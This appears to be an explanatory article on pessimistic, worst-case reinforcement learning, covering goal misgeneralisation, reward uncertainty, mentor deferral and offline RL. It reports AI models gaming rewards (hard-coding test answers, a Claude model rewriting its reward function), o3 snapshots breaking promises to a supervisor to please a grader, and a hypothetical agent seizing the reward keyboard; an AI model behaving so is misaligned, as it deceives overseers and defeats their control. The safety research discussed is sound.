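# Pessimism about explicit rewards and the implicit goals of end-to-end policies

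## What does a pessimistic agent hedge against, and what does an end-to-end policy lack?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Pessimism is a rule for agents that are uncertain, usually about which outcomes deserve reward or what an action will lead to. A pessimistic agent works out how badly each option could turn out under the possibilities it still considers plausible, then picks the option with the best worst case. AI safety researchers are interested in this rule because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, and an agent that hedges against having misread its designer should do less damage when it has. But the rule requires an explicit estimate of the reward or of an action's consequences, along with some account of how wrong that estimate could be. Many AI systems are neural networks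 that map observations directly to actions, and it is not obvious that such networks contain an estimate like this.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and a reward function $R$ returns a number $r_t$. The return adds up the rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less:

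$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts reward, an immediate measure of performance, with value, a long-run measure.

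Some agents also have a model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. A planner uses the model to predict where candidate actions lead and compares their values before acting. Model-free methods improve the policy by trial and error alone.

The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value. If the agent is unsure which reward function its designer intended, it can weight each candidate by its probability $p(R)$ and maximise the average. Pessimism puts a minimum where the average was:

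$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{R \in \mathcal{U}} p(R)\, V_R(\pi) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{pess}} = \arg\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{U}} V_R(\pi)$$

$V_R(\pi)$ is the value of following $\pi$ if $R$ is the right reward function. The collection $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, and each reward function in it is a reward hypothesis, one explicit candidate for what the designer meant. An uncertainty set can also hold value functions or world-models. Where listing hypotheses is impractical, an agent can use a single estimate $\hat V$ with an error margin $b$ and maximise $\hat V - b$. In both versions, the worst case is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value only if the truth lies inside the set or within the margin.

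### A coin and a wall

Suppose an agent is trained on a simple video game in which it runs through each level from left to right. In every training level, a coin lay against the right-hand wall, and the agent was rewarded when it got there. It then faces a level with the coin somewhere else. Its experience so far fits two hypotheses, that the designer rewards getting the coin or that the designer rewards reaching the wall.

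| Plan | If the coin mattered | If the wall mattered | Average, 95% belief in the wall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, then go to the wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Go straight to the wall | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The top row shows 0.9 instead of 1 because the detour takes longer; at a discount factor of 0.99, ten extra steps would reduce the return by about 0.1. An agent that maximises the average return goes straight to the wall, which averages 0.95 compared with 0.9 for the detour, and would keep doing so until its belief in the wall fell below 90%. The pessimist takes the detour because its worst-case return is 0.9, compared with 0 for going straight to the wall.

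The 95% probability on the wall hypothesis doesn't affect the pessimist's choice. It would choose the same way at 99.9%, as long as the coin hypothesis stayed in the set. If a rule excluded hypotheses below 10%, the pessimist would run straight to the wall, as the averager does. Its choice therefore depends mostly on which hypotheses count as plausible. The detour is robust because it collects the coin and reaches the wall, the two things that went with reward in training, so it also earns 0.9 under any hypothesis that splits the reward between them. That floor covers only the listed hypotheses, and it guarantees nothing if the designer really cared about sparing the creatures along the route.

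### What the trained network holds instead

We could instead train a network on the same levels without giving it hypotheses or a planner. In the chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a learned policy as a function $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given the network's weights $\theta$. A value function may help to find good weights, but choosing an action does not require one. Many systems train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Once training ends, the actor can run alone as an end-to-end policy, which maps observations to actions without a separate estimate of reward or value.

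Suppose the network sees the level with the moved coin and gives a probability of 97% to moving right. It is tempting to read that as 97% confidence in the wall. But moving right was the correct move under both hypotheses throughout training, so the number has no split between coin and wall inside it, and there are no two columns to take a minimum over. The character simply goes somewhere. (In experiments on a game of this kind by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.)

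More training on the same levels would not help, because both hypotheses give the same reward on every level and so produce the same updates to the weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that when several functions do equally well in training, which one the model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the solutions that are easiest for it to learn, and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

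Training may still have produced something like a value or a goal inside the network. But nobody specified it, and the network's choices do not have to depend on it the way a planner's choices depend on its table.

The failure in the coin game is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues separate the intended objective $R$ from the behavioural objective $R'$ that the policy appears to optimise. To make "appears to" precise, they compare two explanations of the policy's behaviour. One is a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function, and the other is a mixture of "devices", policies that pursue nothing. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if the intended reward is low in the new environment and the agent mixture gives the observed behaviour a higher probability than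 the device mixture does. The second condition excludes policies that merely got stuck.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that does not require reinforcement learning. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as pursuing that goal well. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally. It must, however, still be capable of the intended task with a little tuning. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The reward function was correct throughout and the agent could observe its past reward, but it followed the new bot too and did not change course as the penalties accumulated.

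A policy's effective goal is whatever its behaviour actually promotes, including in situations unlike its training. This definition describes the policy's behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it.

### Whose goal, and whose hedge

A "bound on the reward" could therefore concern any of these:

- the reward that the designer intended, say a payment for the coin;
- the agent's estimate of that reward, such as the table above or the output of a critic;
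- the effective goal of the trained policy, which might be to reach the right-hand wall.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine whether the policy trained on it pursues the modelled reward. The policy can run to the wall even when the reward model matches the designer's intention almost perfectly, and it can faithfully pursue a faulty estimate. If the estimated value of every plan is within $\varepsilon$ of its intended value, an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate ends up at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best plan available, because it can overrate its own choice by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound depends on the agent choosing by the estimate, so it doesn't apply to a policy that never consults the estimate, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

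Either the agent or the training procedure can do the hedging. The agent can hedge while acting, as the pessimist does when it takes the detour. A cruder method appears in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), where the agent asks an expert for help in unfamiliar coin levels instead of acting on its own. This agent doesn't need a list of reward hypotheses, but it does need a reliable way to tell that a level is unfamiliar. The training procedure can hedge by giving doubtful actions low scores, in the hope that the trained network will avoid them without ever computing a worst case.

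The person deciding whether to deploy the policy can also hedge, but against a different uncertainty. She knows she wants the coin but not whether the policy seeks the coin or the wall, so the columns of her table are effective goals. Say that releasing the policy is worth 1 if it seeks the coin and 0 if it seeks the wall, and that keeping an older, slower system is worth 0.6 either way. If she reasons from the worst case, she keeps the old system. Good results on the training levels are no reason to change her decision, since a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker behave identically there.

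### Is the training reward the policy's goal?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on a reward does not in general make that reward the policy's goal. If it did, much of the difficulty above would disappear, because one could read the effective goal from the training code and reason about its worst case.

The mechanics are on his side to begin with. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, each update has the form

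$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The return $G$ scales a change to the weights that makes the action just taken more likely. It need not be an input to the policy at all. Turner's way of putting it is that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into the network. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, and those presumably concerned rubbish and bins. Computations about the button would grow stronger only if they were already there and helping to produce the action.

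Turner argues that training can select for policies that get high reward without producing policies whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. He adds that selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, which in the coin game includes touching the wall. In his view, the theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy don't apply to real agents, because real agents do not try everything.

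Turner's claim is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. In a note added in September 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximize reward, is a reward optimizer. He also acknowledged that the choice of algorithm might matter and that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

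Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the main reply in the comments on the essay. He granted that learned policies are probably not purely optimisers of anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, "select the actions I expect to lead to reward" will tend to score higher than "try to complete the task", and gradient descent will favour it over time. Steve Byrnes objected that an agent that came to care about the task early on might avoid the experiences that would retrain it. Christiano thought this plausible only if reward and task completion coincide perfectly in practice. If a flawed grader regularly gives slightly more reward for something other than the task, the policy that tracks the grader keeps scoring slightly higher. This seems to be the crux, and it suggests that the answer depends on the training environment. In the coin levels, reward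 always coincided with reaching the wall, so a reward-tracking policy had nothing to gain. Language models train against imperfect graders on many tasks, where such gains are probably common.

In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner rates reward optimisation as more likely than he did in 2022. He concedes that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still regards most so-called reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, as finding an unintended solution rather than pursuing the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

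The best test so far supports Christiano on the direction in which models change during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. With a late snapshot, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. With an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

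The 9% is directly relevant to Turner's definition, because it means that when the late model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly gave up a task it could have finished. Still, this is one narrow kind of situation, and Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A reward-seeking policy also doesn't supply the table that the pessimist needs. Its behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, which is different from what the designer wants. The experiment measures that belief's influence as the difference in behaviour between two copies of a model, and doesn't find an estimate with an error margin in either copy.

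## How does worst-case planning work when rewards are explicit hypotheses?

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduces an agent that has fully explicit beliefs about reward and plans against the worst of them. No computer could run the agent in full, but every step of its reasoning is written down, so we can see what the worst case covers and what the guarantees depend on.

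The agent's hypotheses are world-models. A world-model $\nu$ takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, plus the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. Reward is part of what each model predicts, so coins might pay in one world-model and walls in another. The agent starts with a countable collection $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, each with a prior weight above zero. After every step it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

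$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu) \prod_{k<t} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$. The ratio of two models' weights stays the same as long as they make identical predictions. The coin and wall hypotheses make identical predictions on the training levels, so an agent that starts training with odds of 95 to 5 in favour of the wall finishes with the same odds.

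To build its uncertainty set, the agent ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over that set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, the set contains only the wall hypothesis, because its 95% weight already exceeds 90%, and the agent runs straight to the wall. At $\beta = 0.97$, that weight is not enough, so the set also includes the coin hypothesis, and the agent takes the detour. The switch happens at exactly $\beta = 0.95$. More generally, a hypothesis is always in the set if its weight is at least $1 - \beta$.

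Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses only among deterministic policies, but a pessimistic agent can sometimes do better by randomising. The introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions in which choosing the first with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of $\min\{x, 1-x\}/(1-\gamma)$. Always choosing the same action therefore has a worst-case return of zero, and the best policy is to choose each action with probability $1/2$. Randomising doesn't help in the coin game, because the detour does well under both hypotheses.

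### Not being the first to cause a disaster

Suppose the designers fear some event $E$ that has never happened and that they may not know how to define. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world-model identical to it until $E$ happens, after which reward is zero forever. Until then the two models predict the same things, so their weights keep a fixed ratio $c_E$, just as the coin and the wall stayed at 95 to 5. If $\mu_E$ is in the uncertainty set, any plan that immediately brings about $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent prefers any plan with a worst case above that. Cohen and Hutter prove that

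$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The denominator is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999, far above the 0.97 that was enough for the coin. A long period in which a trusted mentor chooses the actions can help, because it raises the weight on the true world before the agent takes over. Even then, more complicated events require a higher $\beta$.

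The designers only need to know how hard $E$ is to compute, because the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every world-model within some limit on computation, including $\mu_E$. Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of $E$ in a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The theorem concerns actions that cause $E$ immediately. It could also cover slow disasters, because taking an action that will eventually cause a disaster is itself an immediate event, but Cohen warns that recognising such an action may take more computation than the class allows.

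By the same reasoning, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first disaster of a certain complexity will also avoid causing the first breakthrough of that complexity.

### Does such an agent ever do anything?

One objection to pessimism is that the agent might freeze or do something pointless, because in an unfamiliar world almost any action leads to ruin under some hypothesis. This worry has some experimental support. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 work by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

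The agent can defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It computes $X$, the value that this mentor would obtain in this world, and compares it with $Y$, its own best worst-case value. It lets the mentor decide if $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a random positive number. It also defers if $Y = 0$, which means it sees possible ruin whatever it does.

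This breaks the paralysis because the agent observes the consequences of the mentor's actions. Models that predict those consequences badly lose weight, until every model left in the uncertainty set predicts them almost correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor is then close to its true value, and the agent's own policy must have a worst-case value at least as high. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

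The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to pick heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. At any value of $\beta$, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The last assumption ensures that $Y = 0$ only finitely often. The results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen says in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. He adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting.

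The value guarantee also has a subtler weakness. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of this type measure the agent only against what is achievable from its current state. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. After the wrong choice, every action is equally bad, so the agent still meets the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events addresses part of this problem, but only for events that are simple enough given $\beta$.

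Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state. Their agent asks for help in states unlike those it has seen, and both its average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking go to zero, even when some errors are permanent. This result assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and the bound depends exponentially on the dimension of the state space. Some assumption like this seems unavoidable, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm either keeps querying the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's result is consistent with this because their agent assigns some prior probability to the true world and may take any length of time to stop asking.

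So the mentor result shows that pessimism need not paralyze an agent permanently if a competent mentor is available, but not whether a safe agent would become independent within a useful time.

### Blending the average with the worst case

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to give the average some say. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do this for agents that learn from demonstrations. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so a Bayesian version returns a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. Their method, BROIL, then chooses the policy that maximises

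$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[V_R(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[V_R(\pi)].$$

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the policy's average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the average return over the whole posterior, and $\lambda = 0$ gives CVaR alone.

In the coin game with $\alpha = 0.9$, the worst tenth of the agent's belief for the straight run consists of the 5% on the coin hypothesis, where the run returns 0, and another 5% on the wall hypothesis, where it returns 1. The run's CVaR is therefore 0.5. The detour returns 0.9 under both hypotheses, so its CVaR is 0.9. The agent takes the detour unless $\lambda$ is above about 0.89.

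Cohen and Hutter's agent ignored the coin at $\beta = 0.9$, so the two forms of pessimism differ even when their settings look similar. Cohen and Hutter's rule drops the least probable hypotheses before evaluating any policy. CVaR ranks hypotheses by how badly the policy does under them, so an improbable hypothesis counts if the policy fails under it, but only in proportion to its probability. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.01% makes up a thousandth of the worst tenth, whereas under the max-min rule any hypothesis in the set can determine the outcome alone.

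When the environment's dynamics are known and the number of states is finite, BROIL is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In one experiment, a factory must decide at each of four stages of wear whether to replace a machine's parts. Doing nothing usually costs little, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the parts wear. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and $\alpha = 0.99$, the policy that maximised expected return never replaced anything. The fully cautious policy always replaced parts at the last stage and did so with some probability at the second and third. Policies in between gave up a little expected return to do much better under the worst of the sampled reward functions.

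In another experiment, the result of worst-case planning depended on how return was measured. The agent watched a demonstrator who kept to white cells on a grid, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. When BROIL measured return relative to the demonstrator's, its most cautious policy avoided red entirely. When it measured plain return, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because under some reward hypotheses white cells were also heavily penalized and a long detour through them would give a low return.

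*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to neural network policies, continuous actions and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every reward hypothesis, and gives extra weight in the update to the hypotheses under which the policy does worst. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a hypothesis in the worst tail gets six times as much weight, relative to its probability, as one outside it.

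They used those settings to train a simulated robot to collect rubbish. The robot was given three pairs of human demonstrations, with a stated preference within each pair. These left it unclear whether the goal was to pick up rubbish or to stay in the white area where the rubbish lay. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods. Bayesian REX, which used the same kind of posterior but maximised the average reward, collected only 1.6, because the average reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for collecting rubbish.

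In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and no demonstration had entered a region whose reward was uncertain. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region and Bayesian REX spent 13.5, although the results varied widely between episodes and came from only three training runs. On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7. For the rubbish task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results at the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, which somewhat favors their method. Training could also become unstable near $\lambda = 0$. In a navigation task, the policy trained on the tail alone had both a worse tail and a worse average than the one trained at $\lambda = 0.2$.

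### Where the hypotheses come from

The rubbish-collecting robot could consider the right hypotheses because its designers had supplied rubbish, white area and grey border as the relevant features. Doing the same for the coin game would require someone to have already thought of the coin as a feature. Two other systems try to generate alternative hypotheses themselves.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, worked on the coin game itself. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, saving images of the first 50 steps in each and receiving no reward. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tested several agents on 50,000 levels:

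| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Trains on the reward that a human picked out | 71.70% |

The first row is a warning that an agent can get more than half of the coins by bumping into them. The human in the last row supplied one bit of information by choosing between two images, each showing success under one of the hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues call the agent in the third row "prudent", but it maximises an average rather than a minimum. With equal weights the two rules agree on the coin game, because the straight run averages 0.5 and the detour 0.9. They would disagree if the agent gave the wall hypothesis a weight of 95%. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how often it would find the right pair of hypotheses in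 a less tidy environment.

ACE probably benefits from working from images rather than from a trained policy's learned features. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, policies mostly asked for help after they had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and asking at random moments worked as well or better. Further tests suggested that the policy's internal features did not represent the coin at all.

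In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) train many networks to predict reward from the same data, each with different random starting weights, and treat each network as a hypothesis about the reward. The networks agree on familiar inputs and tend to diverge on new ones. The algorithm repeatedly samples $N$ networks and improves the policy under the average reward predicted by the $k$ networks that rate it worst. The "1-of-20" version ($k = 1$, $N = 20$) roughly optimises the policy for the worst 5% of networks.

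In the researchers' simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward of 1 for naming it. An eleventh action, which can be read as asking for help, always earns 0.25. They then tested the trained agent on pictures of clothes and letters. Some network usually predicts a high reward for calling a boot a 5, so an agent that trusts a single network guesses a digit. The 1-of-20 agent plans for the worst of 20 networks. For each digit, the lowest of their predictions is likely to be near zero, while all 20 predict 0.25 for asking for help. Given one picture at a time, this agent asked for help on 89% of clothes, 68% of letters, and fewer than 2% of familiar digits. Many of the letters it did not ask about look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

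When the algorithm had to choose one policy for all the clothes, the figure fell from 89% to 29%. To count as the worst case, a network then had to rate the policy badly across the whole collection, so uncertainty about particular pictures partly averaged out. With only 1% of the training digits, increasing pessimism did not make the algorithm more cautious, because the networks had not learned that help reliably earns reward. The method needs at least one option to which the networks assign similar values.

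The same approach worked in a small driving simulation where obstacles had previously appeared only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer of them. Some of the networks had generalised the penalty for hitting obstacles off the road to those on it. However, the algorithm stores a policy for each state separately and assumes that the effects of actions are known, so it is far from large-scale use.

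### If the intended reward is missing

All these methods depend on having the right hypothesis in the set. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true risk if one member's theory is right, but may be too low otherwise. The paper's bounds on harm therefore require the true theory to have some prior weight.

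More data helps only where the theories make different predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given independent samples from a fixed source, belief eventually concentrates on the true theory, but the proof assumes that no two theories give the same distribution over the data. The coin and wall theories violate this assumption because they give the same distribution on the training levels. If the true theory is missing, belief settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, but these may still predict harm poorly.

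Cohen and Hutter can meet the condition by including every computable world-model, but nobody can carry out the resulting calculation. (Cohen has suggested approximating it with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model in which the agent's plan turns out badly.) BROIL is tractable, but its posterior contains only rewards built from the chosen features, and it also depends on a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human behaviour is much more complicated than any of the standard models, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no realistic model will be entirely free of such errors. An ensemble is limited in a different way, because its members learn from the same data with the same kind of network. If reaching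 the wall is easier to learn than getting the coin, all twenty networks may learn that instead, and planning for their worst case will be no more cautious than planning for their average.

Cohen and Hutter's world-models predict the reward that the agent receives, which may differ from the reward that the designers intended. Suppose an operator types in the rewards. One world-model has reward depend on how satisfied the operators are, and another has it depend on which keys somebody presses. Both fit the past equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the keyboard. The second is literally true, but an agent that acted on it might seize the keyboard, which would be a disaster for the designers. If the uncertainty set includes the first model, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because it would leave the operators unsatisfied. The first model therefore protects the designers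 even though it describes the machinery incorrectly. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument rather than a theorem, and Cohen expects it to work at a much lower $\beta$ than the theorem about unprecedented events requires.

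## What is pessimistic in model-free offline reinforcement learning, and does it reach the policy?

The agents described so far keep explicit hypotheses about the reward and work out a worst case over them. Most practical work on pessimism instead starts from a fixed dataset of recorded experience in which every step has a reward label. Here the agent is pessimistic about the return from actions that the dataset rarely or never contains.

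In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a file of recorded data without further trial and error. This appeals to people who work with robots or patients, because their experiments are slow or dangerous. Each record holds a state $s$, the action $a$ that someone took there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The policy that collected the data, $\pi_\beta$, might be an old controller, a human operator or a mixture of several.

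A model-free method trains a critic on these records. The critic estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Training pulls each estimate towards a target that uses the critic's own estimate one step later:

$$T(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The record supplies the reward and the next state, but the policy being trained chooses $a'$ and may pick an action that nobody took in $s'$. The critic still outputs a value for that action, even though no record constrains that value.

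These errors don't cancel out, because training pushes the actor towards whichever actions have the highest estimates. Suppose that ten untried actions are all worth 0.5 and that the critic misjudges each by 0.2, up or down with equal probability. The probability that it overrates at least one is above 99.9%, so the actor almost always finds an action that looks worth 0.7. The inflated estimate also enters the targets for earlier states. An online agent would try the action, receive 0.5 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error persists and can compound.

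The resulting overestimates can be enormous. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted with actual returns on three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopper. A common precaution is to train several critics and use their lowest prediction, but this still left predictions too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion with two critics, and by between about 2,500 and 885,000 with twenty.

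### Why underestimates cost less

The $2\varepsilon$ bound on an agent's loss assumes that the estimate for every plan is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A fixed dataset can't guarantee this because it contains little information about most plans. But the condition is stronger than necessary if all the errors are in the same direction.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, set out the argument clearly. Let $\hat V(\pi)$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true value $V(\pi)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

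$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is at most zero because the estimate never exceeds the truth. That leaves

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*).$$

So the loss is at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the best policy. The estimates for all other policies can be far too low without doing harm.

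Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version that also covers estimates that are sometimes too high. For any objective $f$ and any stand-in $\hat f$ that the agent maximises instead, the loss is at most

$$\inf_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \Big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \Big),$$

where $x^*$ is the truly best option. The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the stand-in doesn't undervalue much. The second is small only if the stand-in doesn't overvalue *any* option much, so one bad overestimate can ruin the choice.

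They argue that the danger is realistic because bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data leave the value of most policies uncertain. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will probably overrate some of these uncertain policies and choose one, and that policy is probably bad because most policies are.

### Counting the evidence

The simplest way to get a lower bound is to subtract a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. In a problem with a limited number of states and actions, the lower-confidence-bound rule picks the action

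$$\arg\max_a \; \hat r(s,a) - \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(SA/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the average recorded reward and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$. $S$ and $A$ count the states and actions, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure, and $\beta$ sets the amount of caution. If the constants multiply out to 1, an action with an average of 0.7 over 100 records scores $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$. An action with an average of 0.9 over four records scores $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so the rule selects the first action, which has a lower average but more records. A max-min over an uncertainty set that contains every reward function close enough to the recorded averages gives the same choice.

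This rule handles decisions that end after one step. For longer tasks, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a similar margin at every update of the critic, without building a model of the environment. (Model-based methods can apply comparable penalties to doubtful predictions of what happens next.) To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the simple version of their algorithm needs a number of samples on the order of

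$$\frac{H^6 S C^*}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. A refined version needs only $H^4$ in place of $H^6$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, and no algorithm can do better than that by more than logarithmic factors.

The important quantity, $C^*$, measures how well the data cover the best policy. For each state and action, divide how often the best policy would visit it by how often it appears in the data; $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. If the recordings contain everything the best policy does, but a tenth as often, $C^*$ is 10, and the bound requires ten times as much data as it would if the best policy had made the recordings. The data need not cover anything else, but if they omit even one step that the best policy takes, $C^*$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

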